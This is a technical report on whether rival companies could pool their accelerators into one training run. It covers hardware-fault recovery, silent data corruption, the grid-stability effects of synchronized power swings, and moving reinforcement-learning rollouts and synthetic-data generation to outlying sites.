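On a million GPUs, the missing groups would reduce computing power only slightly. If there were 500 groups and each missing one took 10 minutes to recover, between three and four would be absent at any time, a loss of 0.7 percent. The pauses shared by all the other groups matter much more. The table shows the share of time left for training at Meta's rate of 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption, counting only these pauses.

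| Pause after each interruption | One million GPUs in step | Eight islands of 125,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | almost none | 56 percent |
| 3 minutes | almost none | 87 percent |
| 30 seconds | 82 percent | 98 percent |

Meta's system waits 60 seconds before it treats an unresponsive GPU as failed. On a million GPUs, that wait alone would take up 36 percent of the time. Meta's plan to run about a million GPUs in lockstep therefore depends on much faster recovery than its engineers reported in early 2026, or on much more reliable hardware. Lee and colleagues report more than 85 percent goodput for Muse Wonder, but they don't say how many GPUs that run used, so their figure doesn't show whether Meta has achieved this. If the run used 100,000 GPUs, it lost up to four minutes to each interruption.

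Another option is to have several groups process the same data, so that no work is lost if one group fails. *SPARe* (2026) points out that keeping three copies of the work triples the computing, and proposes a form of redundancy that requires less.

### Networks that route around faults

Some faults don't have to stop the run. OpenAI and Microsoft use a network protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which they developed with AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each network card splits its connection into four or eight smaller links, each to a separate network. The card spreads every transfer over many paths, typically more than a hundred. If a packet is lost, the card stops using that path within tens of microseconds and resends only the missing packet. It keeps sending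 test packets along the abandoned path and uses it again once enough of them arrive.

During one OpenAI run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical module repeatedly cut four links. Training slowed by about 25 percent for a minute, then returned to full speed without losing a machine. In a run on 75,000 GPUs, four switches needed a reboot while training continued. In the case Araujo and colleagues describe in detail, the failing switch affected about a quarter of the connections, but training slowed only briefly. The job still stops if the optical module on a GPU's own network card fails, because the card loses all its links at once.

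MRC would lengthen the time between interruptions only modestly. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, switches and cables caused 5.3 percent of interruptions, and timeouts in the communication library caused another 9 percent. Preventing all of these would extend the average time between interruptions on a million GPUs from 169 to 197 seconds. MRC may help more by keeping a run at full speed, since one slow connection delays every machine that trains in step.

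The MRC specification is open and network cards from three makers support it, so Nvidia and AMD machines in a merged run could both use it. TPU pods are a harder case because their chips connect directly to one another. Ding, Pradeep and Singh (2026) found in *OMRC* that MRC handles failures less well in data centers that connect accelerators directly by optical links. Their extension, which also rearranges the links and the exchanges, preserved 95.7 percent of training speed. Neither version helps if the only cable between two sites is cut.

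### Islands that fail separately

Splitting the run into islands limits the damage further, because in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo a fault in one island doesn't pause the others. Google simulated failures in fleets of up to 2.4 million chips, assuming one interruption per chip per year. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports the resulting goodput, which also counts the computing power of missing slices as lost.

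| | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between interruptions | 3.5 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 26 seconds |
| In step, full restart after each fault | 72 percent | 57 percent | 27 percent |
| In step, dropping the failed slice | 88 percent | 80 percent | 58 percent |
| Four islands | 96 percent | 93 percent | 82 percent |
| Eight islands | 98 percent | 96 percent | 88 percent |

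Eight islands with 1.2 million chips in total have the same goodput as a single group of 150,000. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a fleet divided into islands has roughly the goodput of one island on its own.

The simulation assumes that each chip fails about once a year, which is more than five times the rate Meta measured (one failure per 47,000 GPU-hours, or 5.4 years). At Meta's rate, a million GPUs would fail as often as about 186,000 chips in the simulation, which falls between the first two columns. Goodput would then be 80 to 88 percent if failed slices were dropped, and 96 to 98 percent with eight islands.

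The row for full restarts looks too optimistic. Its figures are consistent with losing only 60 to 90 seconds per fault, while Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart 98,000 GPUs. The figures in the row for dropping slices are consistent with losing 20 to 30 seconds, in line with the tens of seconds Google reports for Gemini 2.5. But a merged run across several companies' systems might not recover that quickly.

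The researchers chose the simulation's failure rate arbitrarily and drew the number of failing chips at random for each step, so the basic model leaves out events that hit many machines together, such as a power cut, a faulty software update or a severed cable. Islands should handle such events relatively well if each site is its own island.

To check the effect on quality, the researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on eight islands with failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests. A model trained the ordinary way, without failures, averaged 70.1 and 58.7.

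Reliability alone may not justify islands. At Meta's failure rate, four islands would produce 9 to 16 percent more useful computing than one run that drops failed slices. But offsetting the quality penalty for four islands, described in the previous section, would take 6 to 10 percent more computing, so the advantage is small. Eight islands would gain 11 to 20 percent, less than the 25 to 50 percent penalty estimated from the older experiments. Islands become clearly worthwhile if Google's newer method has no such penalty at large scale, or if rivals can't regroup within about 30 seconds.

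Comparisons between companies are also uncertain because their clusters and definitions differ. According to *FailBench* (2026), no published study had tested the main recovery methods on the same cluster with the same failures. The paper offers a way to run such tests for seven kinds of distributed training and eight recovery methods.

### Chips that compute wrongly

A chip can also give wrong results without stopping or reporting an error. Meta (2025) says that silicon defects often cause these silent errors, and that tracing one to a particular device takes extensive engineering and costly monitoring. When machines train in step, one such error affects every copy of the model.

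Such errors are rare for any one chip, but operators of large runs have to expect them. Google expected one to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from silent errors or invalid numbers. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

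For Gemini 2.5, Google reduced the search to a few minutes. When a training step looked suspicious, the system immediately repeated it with the same data and compared check values from each chip. A healthy chip gives exactly the same result both times. Google repeated about 0.25 percent of steps this way, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, which works out to roughly one error per 6,700 steps. At that rate, the 486,000-step run in the earlier example would have about 73 confirmed errors and spend six hours repeating about 1,200 steps. A fleet larger than Google's would probably have more errors.

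This method catches only errors that make a step look suspicious. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that some faults cause brief spikes in the loss, while others permanently change the parameters. It also found that repeating the latest step limits the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector by deliberately corrupting the forward pass of two small models. The detector caught 71 percent of the errors in one model and 63 percent in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught little more than 40 percent of errors that changed only 10 values.

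Hardware can help find the rest. Google's Ironwood chips test themselves during operation. They also repeat a random sample of their calculations when the circuits would otherwise be idle, so the checks don't slow training. Jouppi and colleagues report that this has found defective chips that every other test had missed.

In a merged run, each firm would have to check its own gradients before sending them, because partners with different chips couldn't reproduce its calculations exactly. The firms would also have to agree on when to withhold a suspicious gradient. Otherwise, one firm's defective chip could damage the model for days while engineers at the other firms searched their own machines.

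### Several operators

Google's engineers found it fairly simple to add the ability to drop slices and repeat steps because a single program controls all the TPUs and has access to the state of the whole system. Rival firms would have to build a shared controller or make several controllers work together.

The firms would also need to find faults quickly without a common monitoring system. Meta's tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds to identify which machine the others are waiting for. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the correct server 97.8 percent of the time. Competitors may not want to share data this detailed. They might not have to if each site holds complete copies of the model, because the joint system would only need to know which group of machines is late, and the site's own tools could then find the faulty one. Each site would still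 have to report trouble within seconds, because the other groups would be waiting.

People would have to step in more often than in any earlier run. Only 3 of the 466 interruptions in Llama 3's training run needed significant manual intervention. At the same proportion, 51,000 interruptions in 100 days would include about 330 that needed it, or more than three a day. If each stopped the whole run for an hour, 14 percent of the time would be lost. Every company would need staff on duty who have the authority to remove a group, and the partners would need to agree that the other groups can continue without it.

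Repairs can cause new faults. Araujo and colleagues mention that technicians fixing one link can disturb neighboring cables. With MRC, their team leaves links in service during repairs, and the network cards determine whether to use them. This reduces the need for coordination, which would be valuable when the technicians and the people running the training job work for different companies.

The partners could simulate many failures before connecting their sites. Meta built a tool that uses ordinary processors to simulate a run on 100,000 GPUs, with stand-ins for the calculations and network transfers. Engineers used it to find that the groups needed 9 seconds to agree on which of them were present, and cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. The tool can't find faults in code that runs on the GPUs, so the partners would still need to test a merged run on the real machines,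 at a size that no single partner could try alone.

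## Do separate power supplies help or hinder a joint run?

Separate power supplies help a joint run more than they hinder it. No single campus yet has enough electricity for a million of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, but a few rivals' campuses together do. The two main difficulties are that machines training in step also raise and lower their power draw in step, and that a site short of power slows all the others unless they take over some of its work.

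### More power than one campus has

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers in November 2026. xAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent to these figures. The figures are estimates, and about one in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4.

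A million B300s would need about 2 gigawatts. New Carlisle has half that, but the three campuses together have 2.8 gigawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2.26 gigawatts in 2028, enough for the million B300s on its own. But the five largest planned campuses, which Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and xAI are building, would then have 9.1 gigawatts together, four times as much as Fairwater.

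Firms can't simply enlarge one campus, because the grid takes longer to expand than data centers take to build. The largest campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. At the end of September 2026, the Texas utility Oncor had data center requests for 293 gigawatts, nearly nine times its network's record demand (Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026)). Many of those projects may never be built. Still, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues' *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers now consider electricity a tighter limit than the supply of accelerators.

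Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it where it is needed. That favors several smaller sites. Utilities also prefer smaller contracts in different regions, because if an AI company went bankrupt, they could replace it more easily with other customers. Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to build single large campuses wherever they can get the power, since one site is simpler to run. Rivals that merged their runs would already have grid connections, so they could give one model more power without waiting for new ones.

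### Why the power draw swings

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the main electrical problem of large training runs. A GPU draws close to its maximum power during the forward and backward passes, but its draw can fall almost to the idle level while it waits for gradients or for a checkpoint. Tens of thousands of GPUs do this at the same moment, so the power draw of a large run can swing by tens or even hundreds of megawatts.

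In measurements of a large job on H100 GPUs, most of the variation in power draw came at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Power grids naturally oscillate at frequencies in and around this range, and a load that pulses at one of those frequencies can amplify the oscillation. Below about 1 cycle per second, power can surge back and forth between distant regions. At 1 to 2.5 cycles per second, neighboring power plants can oscillate against each other. From about 7 cycles per second upward, the long shafts of turbines can twist until they crack.

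In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation of this kind, with swings of about 200 megawatts. It caused no serious disruption, but it stopped only when the unit went out of service. An AI campus's power draw could swing further. If New Carlisle's draw fell by 30 percent during each exchange, it would drop by about 310 megawatts.

Long training steps reduce the danger only partly. The 17.8-second steps in the earlier example repeat much more slowly than the grid oscillates, but an abrupt change in power also contains higher-frequency components. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, simulated one load that pulsed every 5 seconds and another that pulsed every 8 seconds. Both set off a grid oscillation of 0.6 cycles per second, although a load pulsing at that rate had a larger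 effect.

### Three ways to smooth the swings

The quickest remedy is to run extra work on idle GPUs. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that starts extra matrix multiplications when a GPU's activity drops and stops them when training resumes. It slowed training by less than 5 percent. However, it wastes electricity, and a crash in the extra work can also crash the training job. It also requires the cloud company and its customer to work closely together, which would be harder with several cloud companies and several customers.

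Nvidia's GB200 GPUs have a built-in alternative that lets operators set a minimum power level and limit how fast the draw rises or falls. In a simulation based on the measured H100 job, setting the minimum at 90 percent of full power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. At that setting, the draw can still vary by 20 percent of full power, because short peaks reach 110 percent. If a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, this feature alone would not be enough.

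The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically lasts, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the life of the smoothing hardware in some newer Nvidia racks at only one to two years, depending on use.

Batteries or capacitors in each rack would waste the least energy. They charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while the GPUs compute, so they can also lower peak demand. But they cost more, and storing enough energy to cover the start or end of a run would take a lot of space. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend rack storage for repeated power swings and GPU controls for starts and stops.

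The best evidence that smoothing works at scale comes from Meta. Its filler program runs continuously and scales back when it detects that it is delaying the training job. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program removed the training pulses from the power draw of a cluster filling a whole region of buildings, and slowed training by less than 3 percent.

### Several sites on one grid or many

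Spreading a synchronized run over several sites divides the swing in power demand among them, but demand still swings at every site at the same time. If each site is on a separate grid, each grid has to absorb only its own site's share. Rivals' campuses won't always be on separate grids. New Carlisle and Colossus 2, in Memphis, are both on the eastern US grid, while Abilene is on the Texas grid.

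On a shared grid, the result depends on timing and location. Suppose two sites would separately cause oscillations of size *a* and *b* at some point on the grid, and *φ* is the angle between them, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. Together they cause an oscillation of

*√(a² + b² + 2ab cos φ).*

When Krajacic and colleagues simulated two sites in the same area that pulsed together, the oscillation roughly doubled. When one site pulsed half a cycle after the other, it fell to about 3 percent of what one site caused alone. For sites in different areas, the grid also shifts the phase of the oscillations. The oscillations from one pair of sites that pulsed together reinforced each other, while those from another pair partly canceled out.

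Spreading sites apart therefore does not guarantee safety. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated seven one-gigawatt data centers on a simplified model of the western US grid. Dispersed sites caused larger oscillations than clustered ones, contrary to what they expected, because dispersed sites set off more of the grid's natural oscillations. Clustered sites instead risked dangerously low voltage. The simulated sites ran separate jobs, so the results could differ for a single job running in step across all of them. In a second test, on a model of part of the eastern grid, reducing the power swings at the data centers worked much better than using generators to damp them.

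Another option for separate jobs, proposed in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026), is to delay the start of some by a few seconds so that their power peaks don't coincide. Islands could do this because each has its own steps, but sites training in step can't, because they all wait for the same exchange.

### When one site disconnects

Grid operators also worry about large loads that disconnect suddenly. On July 22, 2026, data centers and other loads totaling 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). The same month, federal regulators ordered mandatory reliability standards for data centers (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). PJM and NERC, the body that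 writes such standards, submitted separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

A synchronized run could spread such an event to other grids. If one site disconnected, the others would finish their part of the batch and then wait, so their power draw would fall within seconds. Ordinary hardware faults, estimated in the previous section at about one every three minutes for a million GPUs, would have the same effect. If the three largest campuses paused together and their draw fell by half, 1.4 gigawatts of demand would disappear. Returning to full power would also be a problem because, according to NVIDIA, generators can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. The partners would therefore have to keep filler work running during every pause or lower the power gradually.

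### Sharing a batch by power

Sites with different power limits can divide a batch in proportion to their speeds, just as sites with different chips can. Suppose three sites have 300, 500 and 800 megawatts, use the same chips and train at a speed proportional to their power. Each site's share of the batch then equals its share of the total power.

Suppose the 500-megawatt site must cut its power by a quarter, to 375 megawatts. If the shares of the work stay the same, that site takes a third longer to finish its part, and the others wait. The run then proceeds at 75 percent of its normal speed, although the sites still have 92 percent of their combined power. If the partners recalculate the shares, all three sites finish together again and the run slows by only 8 percent.

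| Site | Normal share | Share after the cut | Time spent working if shares stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 megawatts | 18.8 percent | 20.3 percent | 75 percent |
| 500 megawatts, cut to 375 | 31.3 percent | 25.4 percent | 100 percent |
| 800 megawatts | 50 percent | 54.2 percent | 75 percent |

The change is small for any one machine. The three sites would have about 800,000 accelerators, enough for 400 copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. Each copy would normally process about 63 sequences per step. After the cut, each copy at the affected site would process 51, while each copy at the other two sites would process 68.

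Cutting a GPU's power slows it by a smaller percentage than the cut. Ardestani and colleagues project that lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 900 watts, also a cut of a quarter, slows it by about 12 percent, because memory and network transfers need less power than arithmetic. If the affected site slowed by 12 percent, the whole run would slow by 12 percent with fixed shares and 4 percent with new ones. But Meta already runs these GPUs at 1,020 watts to get more computing from its power supply. Going from 1,000 to 900 watts, a 10 percent cut, slows them by about 7 percent, so a site that has already lowered its limit this way would lose speed almost in proportion to a further cut.

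Different chips would change the shares much more. Meta estimates that GB200s train 1.9 times as fast as H100s in the same 150-megawatt data center. A 300-megawatt site with GB200s would therefore need a larger share of the batch than a 500-megawatt site with H100s.

### Giving up power at peak times

A grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, so it has spare capacity most of the time. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could support another 76 gigawatts of data centers if they agreed to throttle their GPUs for 22 hours a year. Regulators have begun to allow such arrangements. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that they approved a "non-firm" service for large loads in the area of SPP, a grid operator in the central United States. Under a non-firm service, the operator can interrupt a customer's supply when the network is short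 of capacity.

Twenty-two hours is a small loss for a training run. If the 500-megawatt site shut down completely for all 22 hours during a 100-day run, and the other sites took over its share, the run would lose about 0.3 percent of its computing. If the other sites had to stop as well, it would lose 0.9 percent. A site with its own generators might lose nothing. xAI's first Colossus site, for example, uses grid power at off-peak times and switches to on-site generation at peak times.

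Meta has shown that training machines can follow a changing power limit within seconds. When a piece of electrical equipment reaches 97 percent of its limit, a program called Dimmer gradually lowers the power of all the GPUs on that equipment, spreading the reduction evenly so that no single GPU slows the whole job. In a test, engineers lowered the limit on one piece of equipment by 22 percent and started a high-priority job on some of its servers. Dimmer reduced the other GPUs to their minimum setting, which cut their servers' power by about 7 percent, and later restored the power. To cut a site's power by a quarter, operators would probably also have to switch off some groups of accelerators.

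Dimmer works within one company's data center. In a merged run, each site would also have to report its new speed to a shared controller, which would change each site's share of the work before the next batch. With advance notice of a peak, the controller could do this without any waiting.

Islands tolerate changes in power best, because they don't wait for one another and can rejoin after a shutdown. The partners would still need to choose how to slow down an island that has less power. Under the weighting rule in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, an island that takes a quarter fewer steps, each of the usual size, keeps 75 percent of its normal weight in the merge. If it instead takes the usual number of steps but processes a quarter less text in each, it keeps 56 percent.

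However, planned power cuts at peak times don't alone justify choosing islands. Training in step with adjustable shares would lose well under 1 percent of its computing to these cuts, while the quality penalty for four islands was equivalent to needing 6 to 10 percent more computing. Islands become more attractive if sites often lose power without warning, or if grid operators won't accept several campuses pausing at once.

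## Which parts of training can run at sites that never join the synchronized core?

Outlying sites can generate reinforcement learning rollouts or synthetic training text without exchanging gradients. They need a copy of the model and an ordinary data center connection. In the reinforcement learning runs with published figures, generation took between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the work. Generation's share of all training is much less certain, because pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of text, still has to run on the core.

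### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has finished pre-training. Machines called generators run the model to produce several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. A program scores the rollouts, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. The trainer compares the scores within each task and adjusts the parameters to make the better rollouts more likely. It then sends the new parameters to the generators, and the loop repeats.

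| Step | What it needs | What crosses between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Generate rollouts | A copy of the model at each site | Tasks |
| Score them | Mostly ordinary processors | Text and scores |
| Update the model | Fast links among all the training accelerators | Gradients, if the trainer fills several sites |
| Send out the new model | Moderate bandwidth, no exact timing | Parameters |

A generator's copy of the model is also smaller, because it takes two bytes per parameter instead of ten. The 5-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take up 10 terabytes, about half the memory of one full Trainium3 group.

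Generators write one token at a time and must read the model's parameters from memory for each token, so memory bandwidth usually limits them more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI explains that this is why generating a rollout takes more GPU time than the backward pass, although it needs only half as much arithmetic.

### What crosses the long links

Suppose the core sends out new parameters every 10 minutes. The table compares the link speed this requires with the speed a site needs to train in step with the core, where each gradient exchange must take less than 5 percent of the step time.

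| What the site exchanges | How often | Link speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, in pre-training | 17.8 seconds | 90 terabits per second |
| Gradients, in slower reinforcement learning | 2.75 minutes | 10 terabits per second |
| All parameters | 10 minutes | 133 gigabits per second |
| Only the changed parameters | 10 minutes | 3.2 gigabits per second |

The last row is possible because very few stored parameters change in one update. In the 16-bit format that most developers use, a number changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its value. A parameter of 0.02 needs an update of about 0.00008 to change, but a typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which these small updates add up, while the generators' 16-bit copy of that parameter would stay the same for about 26 updates, even if all of them were in the same direction.

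Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of stored parameters stay the same in each update. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that at least 98 percent do in models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. By sending only the compressed changes, they reduced the data sent by a factor of 60 to 101, and the generators still ended up with exactly the trainer's parameters. This does not work for gradients, because almost every entry is nonzero.

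*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this between two of Amazon's cloud regions, using 32 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for training and 64 older H100s as generators. Sending a full trillion-parameter model took 87.5 minutes. Sending only the changes took 2.5 to 5 minutes, assuming that 3 to 5 percent of the parameters had changed, which is more than the 2 percent or so measured in real training. For a smaller model with 3 percent of its parameters changed, the compressed changes were 2.4 percent of the model's full size, which is the ratio used in the table.

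Each site needs to receive the parameters only once, since its machines can pass them on locally. In a test in *TensorHub* (2026), every generating GPU in a second data center waited 7.8 seconds when all of them fetched parameters over the long-distance link. When only one pair of GPUs fetched them, only that pair waited, for 2.5 seconds.

### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the first globally distributed reinforcement learning run for a 32-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect kept the trainer on one trusted cluster and let volunteers generate rollouts on any suitable GPUs they had. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI.

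In each round, the volunteers produced 16 rollouts for each of 256 tasks, and the trainer used them for eight updates. Relay servers then delivered the new 62-gigabyte model in an average of 14 minutes. In the experiment with shorter answers, the volunteers took another 22 minutes to supply enough checked rollouts. Training also took about 22 minutes per round, and because all these stages overlapped, the trainer was rarely idle.

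The model's score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. The run is good evidence that the logistics work. It is weak evidence of how much a model can learn this way, because its starting point, QwQ-32B, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and had little room to improve.

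Prime Intellect also had to guard against volunteers who secretly used a smaller model. Each machine sent a compact fingerprint of its internal results along with its text. A trusted machine could check the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the text was generated, because it could process all the finished tokens at once. Rivals could use the same method to find a site with a corrupted copy of the model. The method tolerates small differences between GPUs, but they would have to test it on TPUs and Trainium.

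### Larger runs in 2026

Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is a much larger example. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model of 1.04 trillion parameters, using GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. The generating clusters were in the United States and Europe. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changed parameters to cloud storage and each generating cluster downloaded them, so none needed a direct connection to the trainer. The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes", a few thousandths of the full model.

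Some supporting services failed partly or completely during the run, but training continued. Meta's experience also suggests that faults are manageable during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues report goodput above 90 percent for that stage of Muse Wonder's training, compared with above 85 percent for its pre-training.

Cursor wrote its training routines only for Nvidia GPUs. The best evidence on mixing chips from different makers comes from Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*. They trained on Nvidia H800s and generated rollouts on H800s, Huawei accelerators and GPUs from the Chinese company Iluvatar. Each chip type had its own cluster, and a 20-gigabit-per-second link connected the clusters. At that speed, sending the 8-billion-parameter model from their mixed-chip tests would take about six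 seconds.

The CadenceRL scheduler moves the longest rollouts to the chips with the most memory bandwidth and gives the cheaper chips large batches of short ones. On mixed hardware, it generated up to 48 percent more text per second than the best competing method, and the slowest rollouts finished up to 64 percent sooner.

Cheaper chips are better suited to generation than their arithmetic speed suggests, because they have relatively more memory bandwidth. At the hourly prices Li and colleagues list, the Huawei and Iluvatar chips deliver 5 to 12 percent less arithmetic per dollar than the H800, but 1.7 to 2.2 times the memory bandwidth per dollar. The same applies to the chips in a merger. A million Trainium3 chips match about 144,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs in 8-bit arithmetic, but about 255,000 in memory bandwidth.

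### How old can a rollout be?

While the generators work, the trainer keeps updating the model, so their rollouts come from an older version. The age of these stale rollouts, in rounds of training, is roughly

*(time to deliver the model + time to generate and check) / time per round.*

In INTELLECT-2 the delay was (14 + 22)/22, or about 1.6 rounds, and Prime Intellect designed the run for a delay of two. Each round contained eight updates, so the trainer was up to 16 updates ahead. Studies count delay differently, so their limits are hard to compare.

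Moderate delays seem harmless. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts up to four steps old, and its rewards matched those of a run without delay. Epoch AI gives 2 to 5 steps as the usual range, and Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended maximum of 8. Much older rollouts can destabilize training because they reflect how an earlier version of the model behaved and can push the current version in the wrong direction. *GAC* (2026) proposes a way to detect and limit such harmful updates.

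There may be little reason to let the generators work more than three batches ahead of the trainer. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from one batch to three, throughput rose, but it fell beyond three.

Distance adds little delay when tasks are long and only the changed parameters are sent. Jiang and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning step for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in which generation took 12,202 seconds (nearly three and a half hours). Sending only the changed parameters would add at most 2.5 percent to that time, compared with 43 percent for sending the full model over the same link.

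Long tasks are a bigger problem, since the model may change several times before a rollout is finished. Cursor's generators switch to new parameters in the middle of a rollout, so at least the later tokens come from a recent version. *DORA* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a method in which each rollout finishes on the version that started it, while other generators already use newer ones. Meituan used this method on thousands of accelerators to train a model of about 500 billion parameters, and it made generation up to 6.2 times as fast.

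### When generator and trainer disagree

A generator and a trainer with identical parameters can still give the same token slightly different probabilities, because they use different software and round differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the trainer then learns from text that, in effect, a slightly different model wrote. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which uses these probabilities to calculate each update, but not for ordinary pre-training.

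A mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the trainer can severely harm training. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports two runs of a 30-billion-parameter model that differed only in their rollout software. One used a common program, and the other used a program that matched the trainer bit for bit. The first run improved until step 280, then its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The second remained stable and reached 0.534.

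The late failure makes short tests on mixed hardware less reassuring. CadenceRL's reward curves closely match those of other methods but cover only 30 rounds. Cursor likewise found that a fast, approximate form of division in its 4-bit calculations made training diverge, but only after about a hundred steps.

A common remedy is to weight each token by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the trainer gives it 0.33, the token counts 1.1 times as much. Multiplying these ratios over a whole rollout is risky because small differences compound. If every ratio is 1.001, the product after 10,000 tokens is about 22,000. Developers therefore cap the weights or discard unreliable tokens, according to *FP8-RL* (2026).

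Mixture-of-experts models also have a problem because a tiny difference can send a token to another expert. Cursor's generators recorded which experts they used for each token, and the trainer used the same ones, except for choices it rejected as implausible. These records increase the traffic back to the core. In a model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers and 8 experts per token, the record takes about a kilobyte per token, compared with about four bytes for the token itself. For 200 million tokens every 10 minutes, that is 2.6 gigabits per second, almost as much as it takes to send the changed parameters in the other direction.

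Making the trainer and generators match exactly would be the surest remedy, but it is unrealistic for chips from different makers. The partners could at least agree on a number format that all their chips support. Cursor trains with a variant of Nvidia's 4-bit format to match its fast generators, but Trainium3 uses a different 4-bit format, so a mixed fleet might have to generate in 8 or 16 bits and lose some speed.

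Researchers disagree about the cause of these failures. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the numerical difference as roughly constant during training and corrects it separately from staleness. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable, and that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer is enough to control it. If that is right, different chips would be less of an obstacle, but no long run with generators from several makers has settled either argument.

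### Synthetic training data

Generating synthetic data is even easier to spread across sites. A model produces problems, solutions or explanations, a program filters them, and a later training run uses them like any other text. The generators can keep the same model for weeks, so they don't need regular model updates and their output doesn't go stale. Small numerical differences hardly matter either, because the later run learns from the text and doesn't use the generator's probabilities.

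The traffic is small. A trillion tokens at four bytes each would take just over five minutes to send through one of the 100-gigabit connections between Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. The 100 trillion tokens in the earlier pre-training example would take about nine hours.

Prime Intellect has organized two such projects. In SYNTHETIC-1, contributors generated two million worked solutions with DeepSeek-R1, and INTELLECT-2 later reused some of the project's coding tasks. For SYNTHETIC-2, the company split the model's layers over several machines, so no machine had to hold the whole model. These projects show that the work is easy to distribute, but not how much a frontier model would gain if rivals' fleets produced far more synthetic text. The benefit could shrink long before the machines run out of capacity.

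### How much of the computing could move

Generation accounts for most of the work in reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 used 4 to 4.5 times as much arithmetic for generation as for training, or about 80 percent of the total. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using two to three times as many GPUs for generation as for training. In the Kimi K2 example, generation took 87 percent of each step, and would still take about 82 percent with a faster method that Jiang and colleagues mention.

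Reinforcement learning's share of all training is harder to establish. The highest figure is for Composer 2.5, Cursor's next model. *Model Drop*, a newsletter, reports that 85 percent of the computing went to Cursor's own reinforcement learning and other later training. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also did further pre-training on code, so reinforcement learning alone must have used less than that. Cursor also started from another company's open model, and a developer that trains from scratch may divide its computing differently.

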